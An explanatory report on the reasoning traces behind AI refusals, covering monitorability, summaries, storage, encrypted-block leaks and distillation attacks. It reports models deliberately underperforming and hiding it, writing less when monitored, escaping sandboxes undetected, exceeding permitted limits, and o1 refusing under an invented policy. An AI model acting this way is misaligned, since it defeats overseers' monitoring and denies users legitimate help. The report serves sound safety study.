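Models may be especially likely to leave their reasoning unwritten when they refuse a request. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, gives AISI's estimate that GPT-6 Astra can, without writing out any steps, solve math problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with at most about 6 minutes for models AISI had tested earlier. Recognizing that a request for a bomb recipe breaks the rules is far easier, so a model probably doesn't need to write much before refusing it.

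Monitors did even worse when OpenAI instructed the model to avoid detection. In one test, the company told its models to deliberately fail questions about dangerous knowledge and hide that they were doing so. A monitor reading only the traces caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberate failures but fewer than 11% of GPT-6 Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch GPT-6 Astra if the model secretly tried to underperform on purpose. The test shows what the model can do when told to, but doesn't measure how often it would do so unprompted. In another test, however, GPT-6 Astra wrote much less once it knew a monitor was reading its reasoning, although nobody had told it to evade the monitor.

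Monitors that saw both the trace and the actions usually did much better, and in several tests they caught every case. One of those tests required the model to solve hard math problems in secret while doing other work. OpenAI takes this as evidence that GPT-6 Astra can't yet hide reasoning it needs to write down.

That is less reassuring for refusals, because a model that declines a request often takes no actions for a monitor to check. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue, as it usually is with a refusal. A plain chat refusal may not get this kind of monitoring at all, since OpenAI describes its misalignment monitor as covering work in which the model uses tools.

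OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor but also behaved better. In a simulation based on 54,218 past coding tasks, the company's monitor flagged 34 cases of serious misbehavior, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is encouraging, but if models get better at avoiding monitors, a drop in flags is weaker evidence that they are behaving well.

The trend seems to have continued with the next model. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

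OpenAI expects reasoning traces to become still harder to monitor as models become more intelligent. In December 2025, it had found that two large runs of reinforcement learning did little harm to monitorability. Eleven months later, however, its *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models that predicted text better before reinforcement learning could also do more without written reasoning. It also found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase models' control over their traces. OpenAI based its prediction on these two abilities, which are imperfect stand-ins for monitorability.

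AISI's results are similar for models from more than one company. Its technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that many of the properties monitors depend on are weakening, some faster than expected.

The institute also found that monitoring only a model's actions has become less reliable in at least one setting. Its researchers had models try to break out of a sandbox, an environment that limits what a model can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. 凤凰网 reports that 45% of the attempts Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Those figures exclude runs where the model refused, which were 64% of Mythos 5.2's total, so its undetected escapes were at most about 16% of all its runs. AISI was testing a pre-release version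 with its safeguards off, in the weakest of the simulated sandboxes. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions.

AISI still considers monitoring useful, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. Monitoring is even harder for outsiders, who usually see only summaries of the reasoning. When AISI tested GPT-6 Astra through the interface ordinary users have, up to 80% of the summaries were missing on long simulated cybersecurity tasks.

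### Read, then discard

For customers with zero data retention, OpenAI's misalignment monitor appears to read each trace live, and the company then discards the text. The monitor runs alongside the model and can pause or end a conversation when it detects a serious problem. OpenAI acknowledges that harm can happen before the monitor acts, and that running it takes significant computing power.

Not storing the data has drawbacks. OpenAI can't always give a detailed explanation of why it stopped a conversation. When requests arrive without a lasting conversation identifier, the monitor still checks each one, but it can't connect them into a full sequence or pause the conversation automatically.

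Reading traces and then discarding them suits dangers that show up within one conversation and need a quick response. It also leaves no stored trace to leak. But the provider gets only one chance to notice a problem. In the base-rate example, the request-only classifier leaves 49,421 refusals unflagged each day, including 20 serious cases. A provider that stores only the flagged traces can't find those 20 later, even with a better monitor.

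Stored traces let a provider investigate incidents, rescan old conversations with better monitors, and look for patterns across sessions. The evidence for these benefits varies a lot.

Of the uses for reasoning traces, investigating incidents has the best record. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026), a report that draws on 25 expert interviews, treats such investigation as a basic part of oversight, along with testing models before release and monitoring them in use. METR, an AI evaluation group, has published an investigation of an incident involving OpenAI's models and the AI company Hugging Face, and AISI has published one of an incident in its own testing. AISI notes that in some earlier security incidents, models from companies other than OpenAI wrongly stated that parts of their environment were simulated before they exceeded their permitted limits. Without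 a record of what those models wrote, investigators would have had only their actions to examine. Such records also matter for deciding who is responsible, a concern that Winter (2026) raises in *Suspicious Minds* about AI that nobody can monitor. But these incidents all involved models that did too much, not models that refused, so the case for using refusal traces in investigations still rests mostly on argument.

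Some evidence supports going back over stored conversations. For its simulation, OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its employees' past work, had newer models redo the last step of each, and ran its monitor on the results. It also reported that 0.76% of the original conversations showed awareness of being evaluated, which suggests that it went back over their stored reasoning with a new question. The case for rescanning customers' old refusals to find dangerous users whom the first monitor missed still rests only on argument.

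Looking for patterns across sessions is an established practice. OpenAI, for example, reviews accounts that repeatedly seek prohibited help and can restrict or ban them. Requests and classifier scores may be enough for this, without the traces. The claim that stored traces would reveal patterns that the requests don't is untested.

So a provider that is mainly looking for dangerous users can probably read traces live, discard them, and keep the requests and scores for as long as its rules allow. A provider that wants to find its model's mistakes needs to store some traces, including unflagged ones, but a random sample may be enough. If the invented provider kept 1% of its traces, it would have 500 a day. If 2% of refusals are mistaken, about 10 of those 500 would be mistakes, which gives the provider around 300 mistakes to study after a month. The sample would include a serious case that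 the classifier missed only about once every five days.

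## Deciding what the user sees

A provider that has the trace behind a refusal can show the user the raw trace, a reasoning summary, a fixed notice or nothing. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all withhold the raw trace and offer summaries. This is a sensible default for refusals, since the trace may contain the details that the model declined to give. It is less useful to people whose requests the model refused by mistake. They mostly need to know which rule the model applied and how to get a person to review the refusal, and a summary gives them only part of that.

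A fixed notice is a standard sentence that the provider attaches to every refusal of a certain kind, so it contains nothing from the trace. When a filter blocks a request before the model reasons about it, the provider can show only a notice.

The developer chooses what to show users from what the provider allows its API to return. A developer can collect reasoning summaries for its own engineers without showing them to users, but it can't show a raw trace that the provider never sent.

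### How a second model writes the summary

The process is roughly the same at each company:

1. The reasoning model writes its raw trace.
2. A second model, the summarizer, reads the trace and writes a shorter account of it. It can work while the reasoning model is still writing, so users can see the summary grow.
3. The summarizer keeps the main ideas and leaves out what its training has taught it to withhold.
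4. The provider sends the summary to the developer, separately from the answer. At Anthropic, the reasoning model never receives the summary.

OpenAI has described the safety part of this in the most detail. In February 2025 it told reporters that it had added a step for its o3-mini model. In this step, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI changes ChatGPT o3-mini to work more like DeepSeek-R1*, the model reviews the raw trace and removes unsafe content. It then simplifies complicated ideas and, as Ukrainska Pravda (2025) reports, can translate the result into the user's language.

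Rewriting the whole trace as a summary has an advantage over cutting out the dangerous lines, because a summarizer that leaves out nearly all the detail doesn't have to locate those lines. The classifiers in the TRACE tests were very poor at locating them.

The summarizer still makes mistakes. The *OpenAI o1 System Card* (2024) reports that OpenAI trained it not to produce disallowed content, then tested it with prompts designed to check refusals. In 0.06% of responses, the summary contained disallowed content but the answer didn't. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* gives the later models' summarizer a safety score of 0.95, which means that about 5% of its summaries broke the company's content rules. That 5% includes summaries of unsafe answers, but most of the bad summaries probably came with safe answers, because o3 and o4-mini did about as well as o1 on the refusal tests, and o1 gave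 almost no unsafe answers to the standard prompts.

The invented provider refuses 50,000 requests a day, so a rate of 0.06% would mean 30 bad summaries a day and 5% would mean 2,500. OpenAI didn't publish a comparable figure for o1's raw traces, so outsiders can't calculate how much harmful text the summarizer removed. Because the two results differ so much, a provider should probably run a safety classifier on the summaries as well as the answers.

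### What the three companies offer

| Company | How a developer gets a summary | What arrives otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sets the display option to "summarized" | An empty reasoning field on the newest models; a summary on Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier |
| OpenAI | Asks for one with the summary option, and may first have to verify its organization | No summary |
| Google | Turns on "thought summaries" in the request | No summary |

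Anthropic calls the empty version "omitted". It has been the default since Claude Opus 4.7, and it applies to Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5. Anthropic says its main benefit is speed, because the answer can start sooner when the server doesn't send the reasoning text first. A third setting, "updates", is in beta. It hides the reasoning but shows short progress notes that the model writes between tool uses. An ordinary chat refusal involves no tools, so this setting wouldn't explain it.

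On Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models, the first few lines of the summary are more detailed than the rest, to help developers improve their prompts. That could matter for refusals because, in one of the models that Yamaguchi and colleagues tested, the opening sentences usually determined whether the model refused. Nobody has published the same test on Claude, so it isn't clear whether the detailed lines would explain a Claude refusal.

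In an example from OpenAI, someone asks for the capital of France. The answer is one sentence, and the reasoning summary is a short paragraph about keeping the answer brief and perhaps adding a hint of the city's charm. Summaries are sometimes missing, though. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a reply that appears to come from the company calls this "known and expected" for some requests, particularly those that include tools. AISI's trouble getting summaries from GPT-6 Astra suggests that newer models have the problem too.

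Google can stream a summary of Gemini's reasoning while the model reasons, and it advises developers to study these summaries when they get an unexpected response. *Gemini の思考*, a newer Google guide, warns that some reasoning, such as reasoning in images, may have no text summary, so developers should write software that can handle an empty summary.

An empty reasoning field is poor evidence that a provider is hiding something dangerous. The developer may have kept the default setting, the summary may have failed to arrive, or the model may have skipped reasoning because the question was easy.

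### Redacted blocks

Anthropic used a different method with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the early 2025 model whose reasoning users could read. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, sells access to Claude and describes the method in its guide *Thinking encryption*. When Anthropic's safety systems flagged part of the reasoning, Anthropic encrypted some or all of the reasoning block and returned it as a "redacted" block. Claude could still draw on the hidden text later, as it could with any other encrypted reasoning block.

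The guide suggests telling users that Anthropic has encrypted some of the reasoning for safety and that this doesn't affect the quality of the response. Developers could also filter out the redacted blocks and display the rest.

This method let users read most of the reasoning word for word and see where parts had been withheld. But someone looking for weaknesses in the safety systems could send many versions of a request and note which ones produced redacted blocks. A summary has no visible gaps, so it helps that person less, but ordinary users can't tell when it omits something.

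According to AWS, Claude 4 models don't produce redacted blocks. Anthropic's current developer guide still describes them but doesn't say which models return them. Developers should keep handling redacted blocks, even if they rarely or never see one.

### Why OpenAI hid o1's reasoning

Withholding the raw reasoning trace from users became standard practice with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) lists monitoring, user experience and competitive advantage among the reasons, but explains only the first.

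OpenAI wanted to be able to read the trace for signs that the model was, for example, manipulating the user. This works only if the model can write freely, so the company concluded that it couldn't train the trace to follow company policy or to please users. A trace without that training might contain things OpenAI didn't want users to read, so it showed them a summary. OpenAI acknowledged that hiding the trace had disadvantages and tried to make up for them by training the model to repeat useful ideas from the trace in its answer.

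A company can monitor a trace that its users can also read, so hiding the trace helps monitoring only indirectly. If users could see every ugly sentence in it, the company would be under pressure to train the model to stop writing such sentences, and OpenAI later found that this kind of training can teach a model to hide its intentions.

In the same announcement, OpenAI says it taught the model its safety rules and how to reason about them. That seems to conflict with leaving the trace free of policy training, especially for refusals, where the model reasons about those rules. OpenAI may have meant that it taught the model to use the rules but didn't penalize it for individual bad thoughts.

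OpenAI also had a competitive reason to hide o1's reasoning, since rivals could use the traces for distillation. eWeek's *OpenAI’s o3-mini Model Reveals More of Its Thought Process Behind Responses* reports that OpenAI threatened to ban users who tried to trick o1 into revealing its full reasoning.

Competition then created pressure to show more. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which displayed its full reasoning, and users liked it. Within weeks OpenAI introduced the longer summaries for o3-mini. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, acknowledged in a post quoted in *OpenAI now reveals more of its o3-mini model's thought process* (2025) that the summaries still weren't the raw traces, but called them "a big step closer". By then OpenAI was telling reporters that it hid the raw trace because it was hard to understand, a reason that had much more to do with user experience than with monitoring.

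### Models whose traces anyone can read

R1 and the two gpt-oss models that OpenAI released in August 2025 are open-weight, so no provider can withhold their raw traces.

OpenAI intended the reasoning traces for the people running gpt-oss, not for their users. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the models label each piece of text with a channel that indicates who should see it. Reasoning goes into the "analysis" channel and text for users goes into "final". LM Studio's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, a download page for a related model that sorts content by a developer's own rules, describes the full reasoning as useful for debugging and trust but "not intended for end users".

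Despite the labels, an operator can display the analysis channel by changing a few lines of code. The guidance matters mainly for companies that build products on these models. They should treat the raw trace as internal text. If they want users to see some reasoning, they have to supply the summarizer and its safety checks themselves.

### The case for showing more

People who want providers to show more reasoning make several arguments, and only some of them require showing the raw trace to users.

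A reasoning trace can explain a refusal when the answer doesn't. Outside testers found some of o1's refusals terse and sometimes preferred GPT-4o, an older model that gave more explanation. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asked o1 for help writing a study plan, apparently for a university application in China, and got a one-sentence apology. In its reasoning, o1 had cited warnings about using AI to cheat, classed a study plan as cheating and refused under an OpenAI policy that didn't exist.

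OpenAI ran a monitor over about 100,000 o1-preview responses to artificial prompts. The monitor flagged 91 of them, or 0.09%, because the model had invented a policy and withheld information to comply with it. That rate covers responses to all kinds of prompts, not just refusals, so the rate among refusals could be much higher.

A provider can explain a refusal without showing the trace. In 2025, Anthropic sent no message with a filter's refusal and left developers to write their own. Its API now returns a policy category and a one-sentence explanation, although Anthropic notes that both are empty when the refusal doesn't fit a named category. These fields cover only the filter's refusals. When the model itself refuses, as o1 did with the study plan, the user depends on whatever explanation the model wrote.

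Users also need some account of the reasoning to contest a refusal. The student with the study plan could have replied that no rule forbade it, but only after learning that the refusal was based on a supposed rule. Even then, a user who argues in the same conversation may get another refusal. Anthropic tells developers to remove or rephrase a message that a filter refused, or clear the conversation, because the refusals will otherwise continue.

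The reply is that an exact account of the reasoning also helps people who want to get around the rules, since they can change whatever the model objected to and try again. That is a good reason to withhold the details from users, but not from a reviewer. The provider can let the user appeal and have a member of staff read the raw trace. (Whether the law gives users a right to see it is a separate matter.)

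The case for showing the full trace is stronger for debugging. Ukrainska Pravda notes that R1's visible reasoning helps users find where the model went wrong, and OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends that developers use that model's reasoning for much the same purpose. A summary is often enough to show that a model misread a question, but it is less useful when the mistake lies in one phrase, which the summarizer may have reworded or dropped.

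Outside auditors have a good case for seeing the raw text. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* (2025), a post from the Social Science Research Council, argues for giving full traces to businesses that use AI in critical work, enough data to safety researchers to test their methods, and auditable records to regulators. When Apollo Research tested o1 for scheming in 2024, it had no access to the hidden trace and had to prompt the model for brief summaries of its reasoning, from which a scheming model could have left out the important part. By 2026, AISI was reading raw traces from GPT-6 Astra. A provider can therefore give auditors this access without showing users anything more, although it then gets to choose its auditors.

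Customers also complain about paying for text they can't read. Willison called this frustrating in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, written when o1 came out. All three companies still charge for the full reasoning, whether or not they return a summary. If a request to OpenAI uses up its token limit during the reasoning, which can happen, the developer pays and gets no answer.

When Anthropic's filter blocks a request before any output, the company still charges for it if the category is biology, building competing AI models or extracting the model's reasoning, but not if it is cybersecurity or general harms. Anthropic says that charging discourages large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards and that it measures few false alarms in the categories it charges for, though a biologist whose request is wrongly blocked still pays.

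I don't think the complaint about price justifies releasing the traces, since customers pay for plenty of work whose drafts they never see. The complaint does justify giving them an accurate token count. The companies provide one, but customers can't check it against the text of the traces.

### When the summary is wrong

Most of the replies above assume that the summary is accurate. The reports on o3-mini noted that OpenAI's earlier summaries were sometimes wrong, and in June 2025 *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* found no tools for checking how closely a summary matches the full trace. Outsiders can't check a summary's accuracy without the trace. Even an accurate summary can mislead if the trace doesn't reflect what drove the model's decision.

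An inaccurate summary could be especially harmful after a mistaken refusal. If a summarizer had described o1's reasoning about the study plan as "checking academic integrity rules", the student might have believed the rule existed. A provider can measure this problem privately. It could give one group of reviewers the raw traces of a few hundred refusals and another group the summaries, ask both why the model refused, and count how often the two groups' answers differ.

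### When a request for the reasoning is refused

A user who distrusts the summary might ask the model to write out its reasoning in the answer. On several recent Claude models, including Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, that request can lead to a refusal that Anthropic categorizes as "reasoning_extraction".

A prompt usually triggers this refusal by asking for the model's thinking word for word or in a fixed format. It might tell the model to fill in a scratchpad before answering, or to keep a running log of its private notes. The request can also be in a developer's hidden instructions or a tool's description, so a user may get this refusal without having asked for any reasoning. Anthropic doesn't recommend a fallback model for this category and tells developers to change the prompt.

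Users can still ask for a short explanation, the evidence behind a result or a summary of what the model did. "Why did you refuse?" should therefore usually be acceptable, while "print your exact reasoning" may not be. However, the model writes the explanation afterwards as new text, which may differ from its original reasoning.

### A wrongly refused toxicology student

Suppose a toxicology student preparing for an exam on treating farm workers asks why a common family of pesticides is poisonous to people. The model refuses because some chemical weapons act on the body in a similar way. The table shows three versions of what the student might see. The refusal and all the wording are invented.

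| Version | What the student sees | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed notice | "I can't help with this because it may involve dangerous substances." | The general topic |
| Reasoning summary | "The model compared the question with its rule on chemical weapons and decided that an explanation could help someone cause harm." | The rule and the mistaken comparison |
| Raw trace | The question again, the wording of the rule, a guess that the student wants to poison a relative, the start of a list of the most toxic compounds, and the decision to refuse | All of the above, plus the accusation and the list |

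The student can't tell from the notice whether the problem was the topic, the wording or a missing explanation of purpose. Someone with bad intentions also learns almost nothing from it.

The summary lets the student correct the request by mentioning the exam and asking about treatment, and the new request would probably succeed. A poisoner could make the same change, so the provider has to judge how much the answer would help a poisoner. Textbook material like this would probably help very little. The summary also leaves out the guess about a relative. If that guess was the real reason for the refusal, the student will be responding to the wrong reason.

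Showing the raw trace would give the student the best grounds for a complaint. It would also mean accusing an innocent person of planning a murder and giving the list of compounds to anyone who got the same response.

I would give this student a notice naming the rule, with a warning that the model may have applied it wrongly and an offer of review by a person. The reviewer would read the raw trace and could see both the mistaken comparison and the guess. If 1% of the invented provider's 50,000 daily refusals led to an appeal, reviewers would have 500 traces to read each day. At five minutes each, that would take about 42 hours, or slightly more than a full working day for five people. The provider would also have to keep each trace until the appeal deadline had passed.

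## Storing and sending traces without leaking them

The reviewer handling the toxicology student's appeal would read the trace on the provider's servers, but by then the provider would probably have sent a copy to the developer. When a model reasons and then refuses, the API often sends the developer's software an encrypted reasoning block along with the refusal. The developer's database would then contain the guess about a poisoned relative and the list of compounds, encrypted so that the developer can't read them.

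In 2026, outsiders recovered reasoning that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had encrypted. Anthropic and OpenAI have since restricted which reasoning blocks their servers will accept. As a result, some developers have had to rewrite software or pay for extra tokens.

### Why the trace travels

The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026) that many API conversations have no lasting session on the provider's servers, for example because the customer has zero data retention or the developer's software manages the conversation. If the user asks something else after a refusal, the software sends back the whole conversation, including the encrypted reasoning block, which the provider decrypts for the model.

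Developers may be storing these blocks without having asked for them. OpenAI's main API now returns encrypted reasoning by default, and developers who manage their own conversations are supposed to send every item back. OpenAI's *Conversation state* describes the alternative of letting the company's servers keep track of the conversation.

### Who holds what

| | The provider stores the conversation | The developer stores the conversation |
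|---|---|---|
| Who holds the trace | The provider | The developer has an unreadable copy and the provider has the key |
| What deletion takes | The provider erases its record and any backups | The developer erases every copy of the block, including those in logs and backups |
| What a thief gets from the developer | Whatever requests and answers the developer logged | The full conversation, plus the blocks |
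| What a thief gets from the provider | Conversations from many customers | Possibly the key, which would open blocks stolen elsewhere |

In either arrangement, the provider may also have its own abuse-monitoring logs, which a thief could take as well.

If the invented provider stored every refusal's trace for 30 days, it would have 1.5 million of them in one place. If developers stored the blocks instead, one with 1% of the traffic would have 15,000. A single theft would then yield far fewer traces, and the thief would still need a way to read them. But thousands of developers would be guarding text whose contents they couldn't check, and some would guard it badly.

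The key used to encrypt a trace matters as much as where the trace is stored. Green inferred from his tests that OpenAI and Anthropic were each probably using a single key for all customers' reasoning and not changing it often. A customer with zero data retention might keep its reasoning blocks in its own database but still depend on the same key as the provider's other customers.

Whether accounts share a key also affects what a provider can promise about deletion. If each account had its own key, the provider could destroy that key and make every copy of the account's blocks unreadable. Destroying a shared key would break every other customer's conversations too.

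Encryption also doesn't hide how much the model reasoned. The size of the encrypted block, the token count and the response time all give a rough idea. Someone who sees a one-sentence refusal with a very large block can guess that the request was difficult for the model. Green considers this kind of leak more fundamental than weak key management, because better encryption won't fix it.

### The leaks of 2026

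Green reported his concerns to both companies before publishing them. OpenAI told him it couldn't reproduce the result, and Anthropic saw no security implications but said it might warn developers in its documentation.

Schneier's *Stealing AI Reasoning Traces* (2026) quotes an August paper whose researchers recovered hidden reasoning from all three companies' models. They found 367 pieces of personal information and 182 credentials in 315,320 blocks from public repositories. They also showed that the hidden reasoning behind a refusal could contain hazardous detail, but did not measure how often it does.

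By then OpenAI had already dealt with a much larger operation. Its *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on September 30, describes an organized attempt to extract protected reasoning that began in the first week of July. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that the company saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on July 24 and 25. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by July 28, when OpenAI says it fully disrupted the campaign. The 16,000 prompts were attempts, so they don't show how much reasoning was extracted.

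OpenAI says the operators got its models to reproduce protected reasoning in a readable form. Good encryption wasn't enough to prevent this, because the provider's own service has to decrypt the blocks to make use of them. OpenAI also says the operators did not break its encryption, compromise a database or get direct access to stored user conversations, which is fairly reassuring for ordinary users. The personal information in the August paper came from logs that developers had published themselves.

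OpenAI attributes a "core cluster" of the activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models. OpenAI isn't sure that all the activity was related. Johnson notes that OpenAI published no technical evidence for the attribution and declined to give more information "for security reasons", so outsiders can't check it.

In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) made a similar accusation with somewhat more support. It alleges that three Chinese companies generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributes over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic cites internet addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, other companies' observations, but it didn't publish the underlying records. It says Moonshot later tried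 to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces.

US security agencies issued their own warning in September, naming six Chinese companies. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the allegations as having no factual or legal basis and called distillation a neutral, widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*.

The ministry is right that distillation is common. *Adversarial Distillation*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, lists making smaller versions of a company's own models as a legitimate use. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* argues that distilling from closed models has long been a gray area. Its author's team built the Olmo models partly that way, and it says xAI has distilled from OpenAI. But a provider should fix the flaw regardless of who ran the July campaign or how unusual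 their aims were.

### What the exact words are worth

The companies object to distillation partly because it takes their work. They also argue that it is a safety risk, because a model trained on another model's output can learn to find software flaws without learning to refuse dangerous requests.

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on November 20, tests whether hiding the exact trace helps prevent this. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026), gives the details. A model in roughly the same class as GPT-6 Astra did programming and defensive security work. OpenAI trained two copies of the same student model on records of that work, one with reasoning summaries and the other with full traces. It then gave both a light round of reinforcement learning and tested their cybersecurity skills. One test, ExploitBench, measures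 how far a model can exploit known flaws in software such as browser components.

| Test | When tested | Reasoning allowed | Score with summaries (%) | Score with full traces (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before reinforcement learning | Maximum | 13.9 | 20.3 |
| ExploitBench | After | Maximum | 26.2 | 36.0 |
| ExploitBench | After | Low | 18.0 | 13.6 |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before | Maximum | 1.5 | 13.3 |
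| SEC-bench Pro | After | Maximum | 30.6 | 38.4 |

The maximum reasoning budget was about 520,000 tokens and the low setting about 16,000. The student trained on full traces did better on both tests when the budget was large, but the student trained on summaries was ahead on ExploitBench when it was small. This may be because full traces teach a model to reason at length, which doesn't help if it has to stop early. OpenAI is still checking whether the results hold for other student models and training methods.

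A light round of reinforcement learning shrank the gap from 11.8 points to 7.8 on SEC-bench Pro, but the gap grew from 6.4 points to 9.8 on ExploitBench. So the experiment supports protecting exact traces, but it doesn't show that publishing summaries is safe.

The experiment used traces of permitted work, and traces of refusals are probably much less attractive to someone training a competing model. A company that wants its model to program better would gain little from 50,000 explanations of why another model refused to help. The people most interested in a refusal's trace are more likely to want the dangerous details in it, and they need only one trace to get them.

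OpenAI's main result comes from internal tests in which attacks aimed at reasoning from earlier requests succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, but 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning about the current request, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. Six attacking models adapted their approach as they went, using only what an outside user could see. Both the model and the safeguards changed between the two tests, so the figures don't show which change helped more.

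If each attack had an independent 0.2% chance of success, someone who wanted 100,000 traces would need about 50 million attacks, which would be very hard to hide. At the old rate, they would have needed about 185,000. Someone who wanted one particular trace would need about 500 attacks on average. Real attempts aren't independent, and the provider might ban the account long before the 500th, but the improvement protects better against mass copying than against someone patiently trying to get one trace.

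### Tying a block to where it came from

Most of the repairs follow from treating an encrypted block as valid only in the session and account where it was created. Green recommended this before the companies adopted it.

If a block is tied to an account, the provider's servers will read it only for the account that created it. If a developer accidentally publishes a log, strangers who download it can't use their own accounts to recover the reasoning. Anthropic gives this as one purpose of its rule. The other is to stop distillers from moving collected transcripts to new accounts after it bans the old ones.

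To tie a block to its conversation, the provider also checks what came before it. The provider can, for example, put a fingerprint of the earlier messages inside the encrypted block, then recompute it when the block comes back and compare the two. The provider wouldn't have to store the conversation, so the check could work for customers with zero data retention.

If the context has changed, the provider should keep the model from reading the block, either by rejecting the request or by dropping the block and letting the model continue without it. Rejecting the request interrupts the user's work but alerts the developer immediately. If the provider drops the block without telling the developer, the work continues, but the developer may notice only that answers have become slower and more expensive. With GPT-6.2, OpenAI drops all the reasoning that follows an edited message.

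Neither check helps if a model writes its reasoning into the answer. Both companies therefore look for attempts to extract reasoning. OpenAI's output classifiers also check what the model sends to outside tools, since that can contain reasoning that doesn't appear in the answer. OpenAI recommends that other providers do the same and retest every successful attack whenever they update their defenses.

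The companies also act against the accounts, with OpenAI taking action against thousands to tens of thousands a week. OpenAI's usage policies now explicitly forbid extracting protected reasoning, and anyone reselling direct access to its models needs approval first. Resellers matter because one proxy network can run many fraudulent accounts. Anthropic found one running more than 20,000 at once.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that its measures cut the amount of data distillers collect by around 90 to 99%. The company puts wrongly blocked requests at under 0.1%, according to 日本時事新聞, which found no comparable figure from OpenAI. For the invented provider, 0.1% of 10 million daily requests would be 10,000 a day, a fifth as many as it already refuses, and could cause a lot of complaints.

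### Anthropic's rules and what they cost

Anthropic calls its context check "preserved thinking". According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the check applies to every account on the newest models. On several other models it applies only to newer accounts, because the company says it sees the most distillation among them. The rule tying blocks to accounts covers a slightly different set of models.

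| Model | Context check for accounts created since August 31, 2026 | Context check for older accounts | Block tied to its account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Yes | No | Not listed |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Yes | No | Not listed |

A business that opened its account in 2025 and uses Opus 5.5 therefore seems to get neither protection for its blocks, although Anthropic's classifiers still apply. If it handles many sensitive refusals, it has a reason to move to a model with both protections.

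When a request fails the context check, the API returns an error. Developers can choose to have the API drop the affected blocks instead and list them in the response. Anthropic warns that dropping blocks this way can greatly increase output tokens and recommends it only as a stopgap. If a block comes from an unlinked account, the API drops it without returning an error. Accounts in the same parent organization are linked automatically, so a company with several teams on Claude shouldn't normally have this problem.

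Developers whose software rewrites earlier parts of a conversation are the most affected. Some replace old messages with a summary to save space (compaction), and others insert reminders or change the available tools partway through a job. Anthropic offers compaction and a way to change tools without editing earlier turns, both in beta. OpenAI also offers compaction, and otherwise advises developers to add to the end of a conversation and leave earlier parts unchanged. People who use Claude's own apps don't need to change anything.

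An edit near the end of a task affects very little, but changing the first message of a 40-step task affects the reasoning from every later step, and the model may have to redo much of it.

Removing a refused message immediately, as Anthropic advises, leaves the context of all the earlier blocks intact. If the software waits until the model has reasoned through several more replies, removing the message changes the context of those replies, and their blocks will fail the check. Deleting a user's name from the middle of an active conversation causes the same problem. Developers can avoid this by editing personal details out of an archived copy once the conversation is over.

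O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, argues that customers need the reasoning because it is often the first sign that an automated process is going wrong, and that without it a bad process runs longer unnoticed. That is a serious argument against hiding raw traces, but it applies less to these repairs, because developers who followed the rules couldn't read the blocks before the repairs either. They lose some freedom to edit conversations, and some money when they make a mistake.

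### Before sharing a log that contains refusals

An operator is anyone who runs software built on one of these models and keeps its records. Operators share logs to report bugs, publish research or show how an AI agent did a job. Anthropic warns that a log's encrypted blocks can contain private information even when its readable text does not. An operator should check several things before sharing a log.

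1. Does the log contain encrypted reasoning? Anthropic puts it in a field called "signature" and in redacted blocks, OpenAI calls it "encrypted_content", and Google attaches signatures to reasoning steps. Delete these from the shared copy. The recipient can't properly use them, and the operator only needs them to continue the conversation.

2. Where else could reasoning appear? Check the summaries, any partial answer that a filter cut off, and the text that the model sent to outside tools. If a second model took over after a refusal, the first model's blocks may still be in the response.

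3. Does the readable part identify anyone? A summary may repeat a name or diagnosis from the request, or include the model's guess about what the user intended. Removing the blocks doesn't remove any of this.

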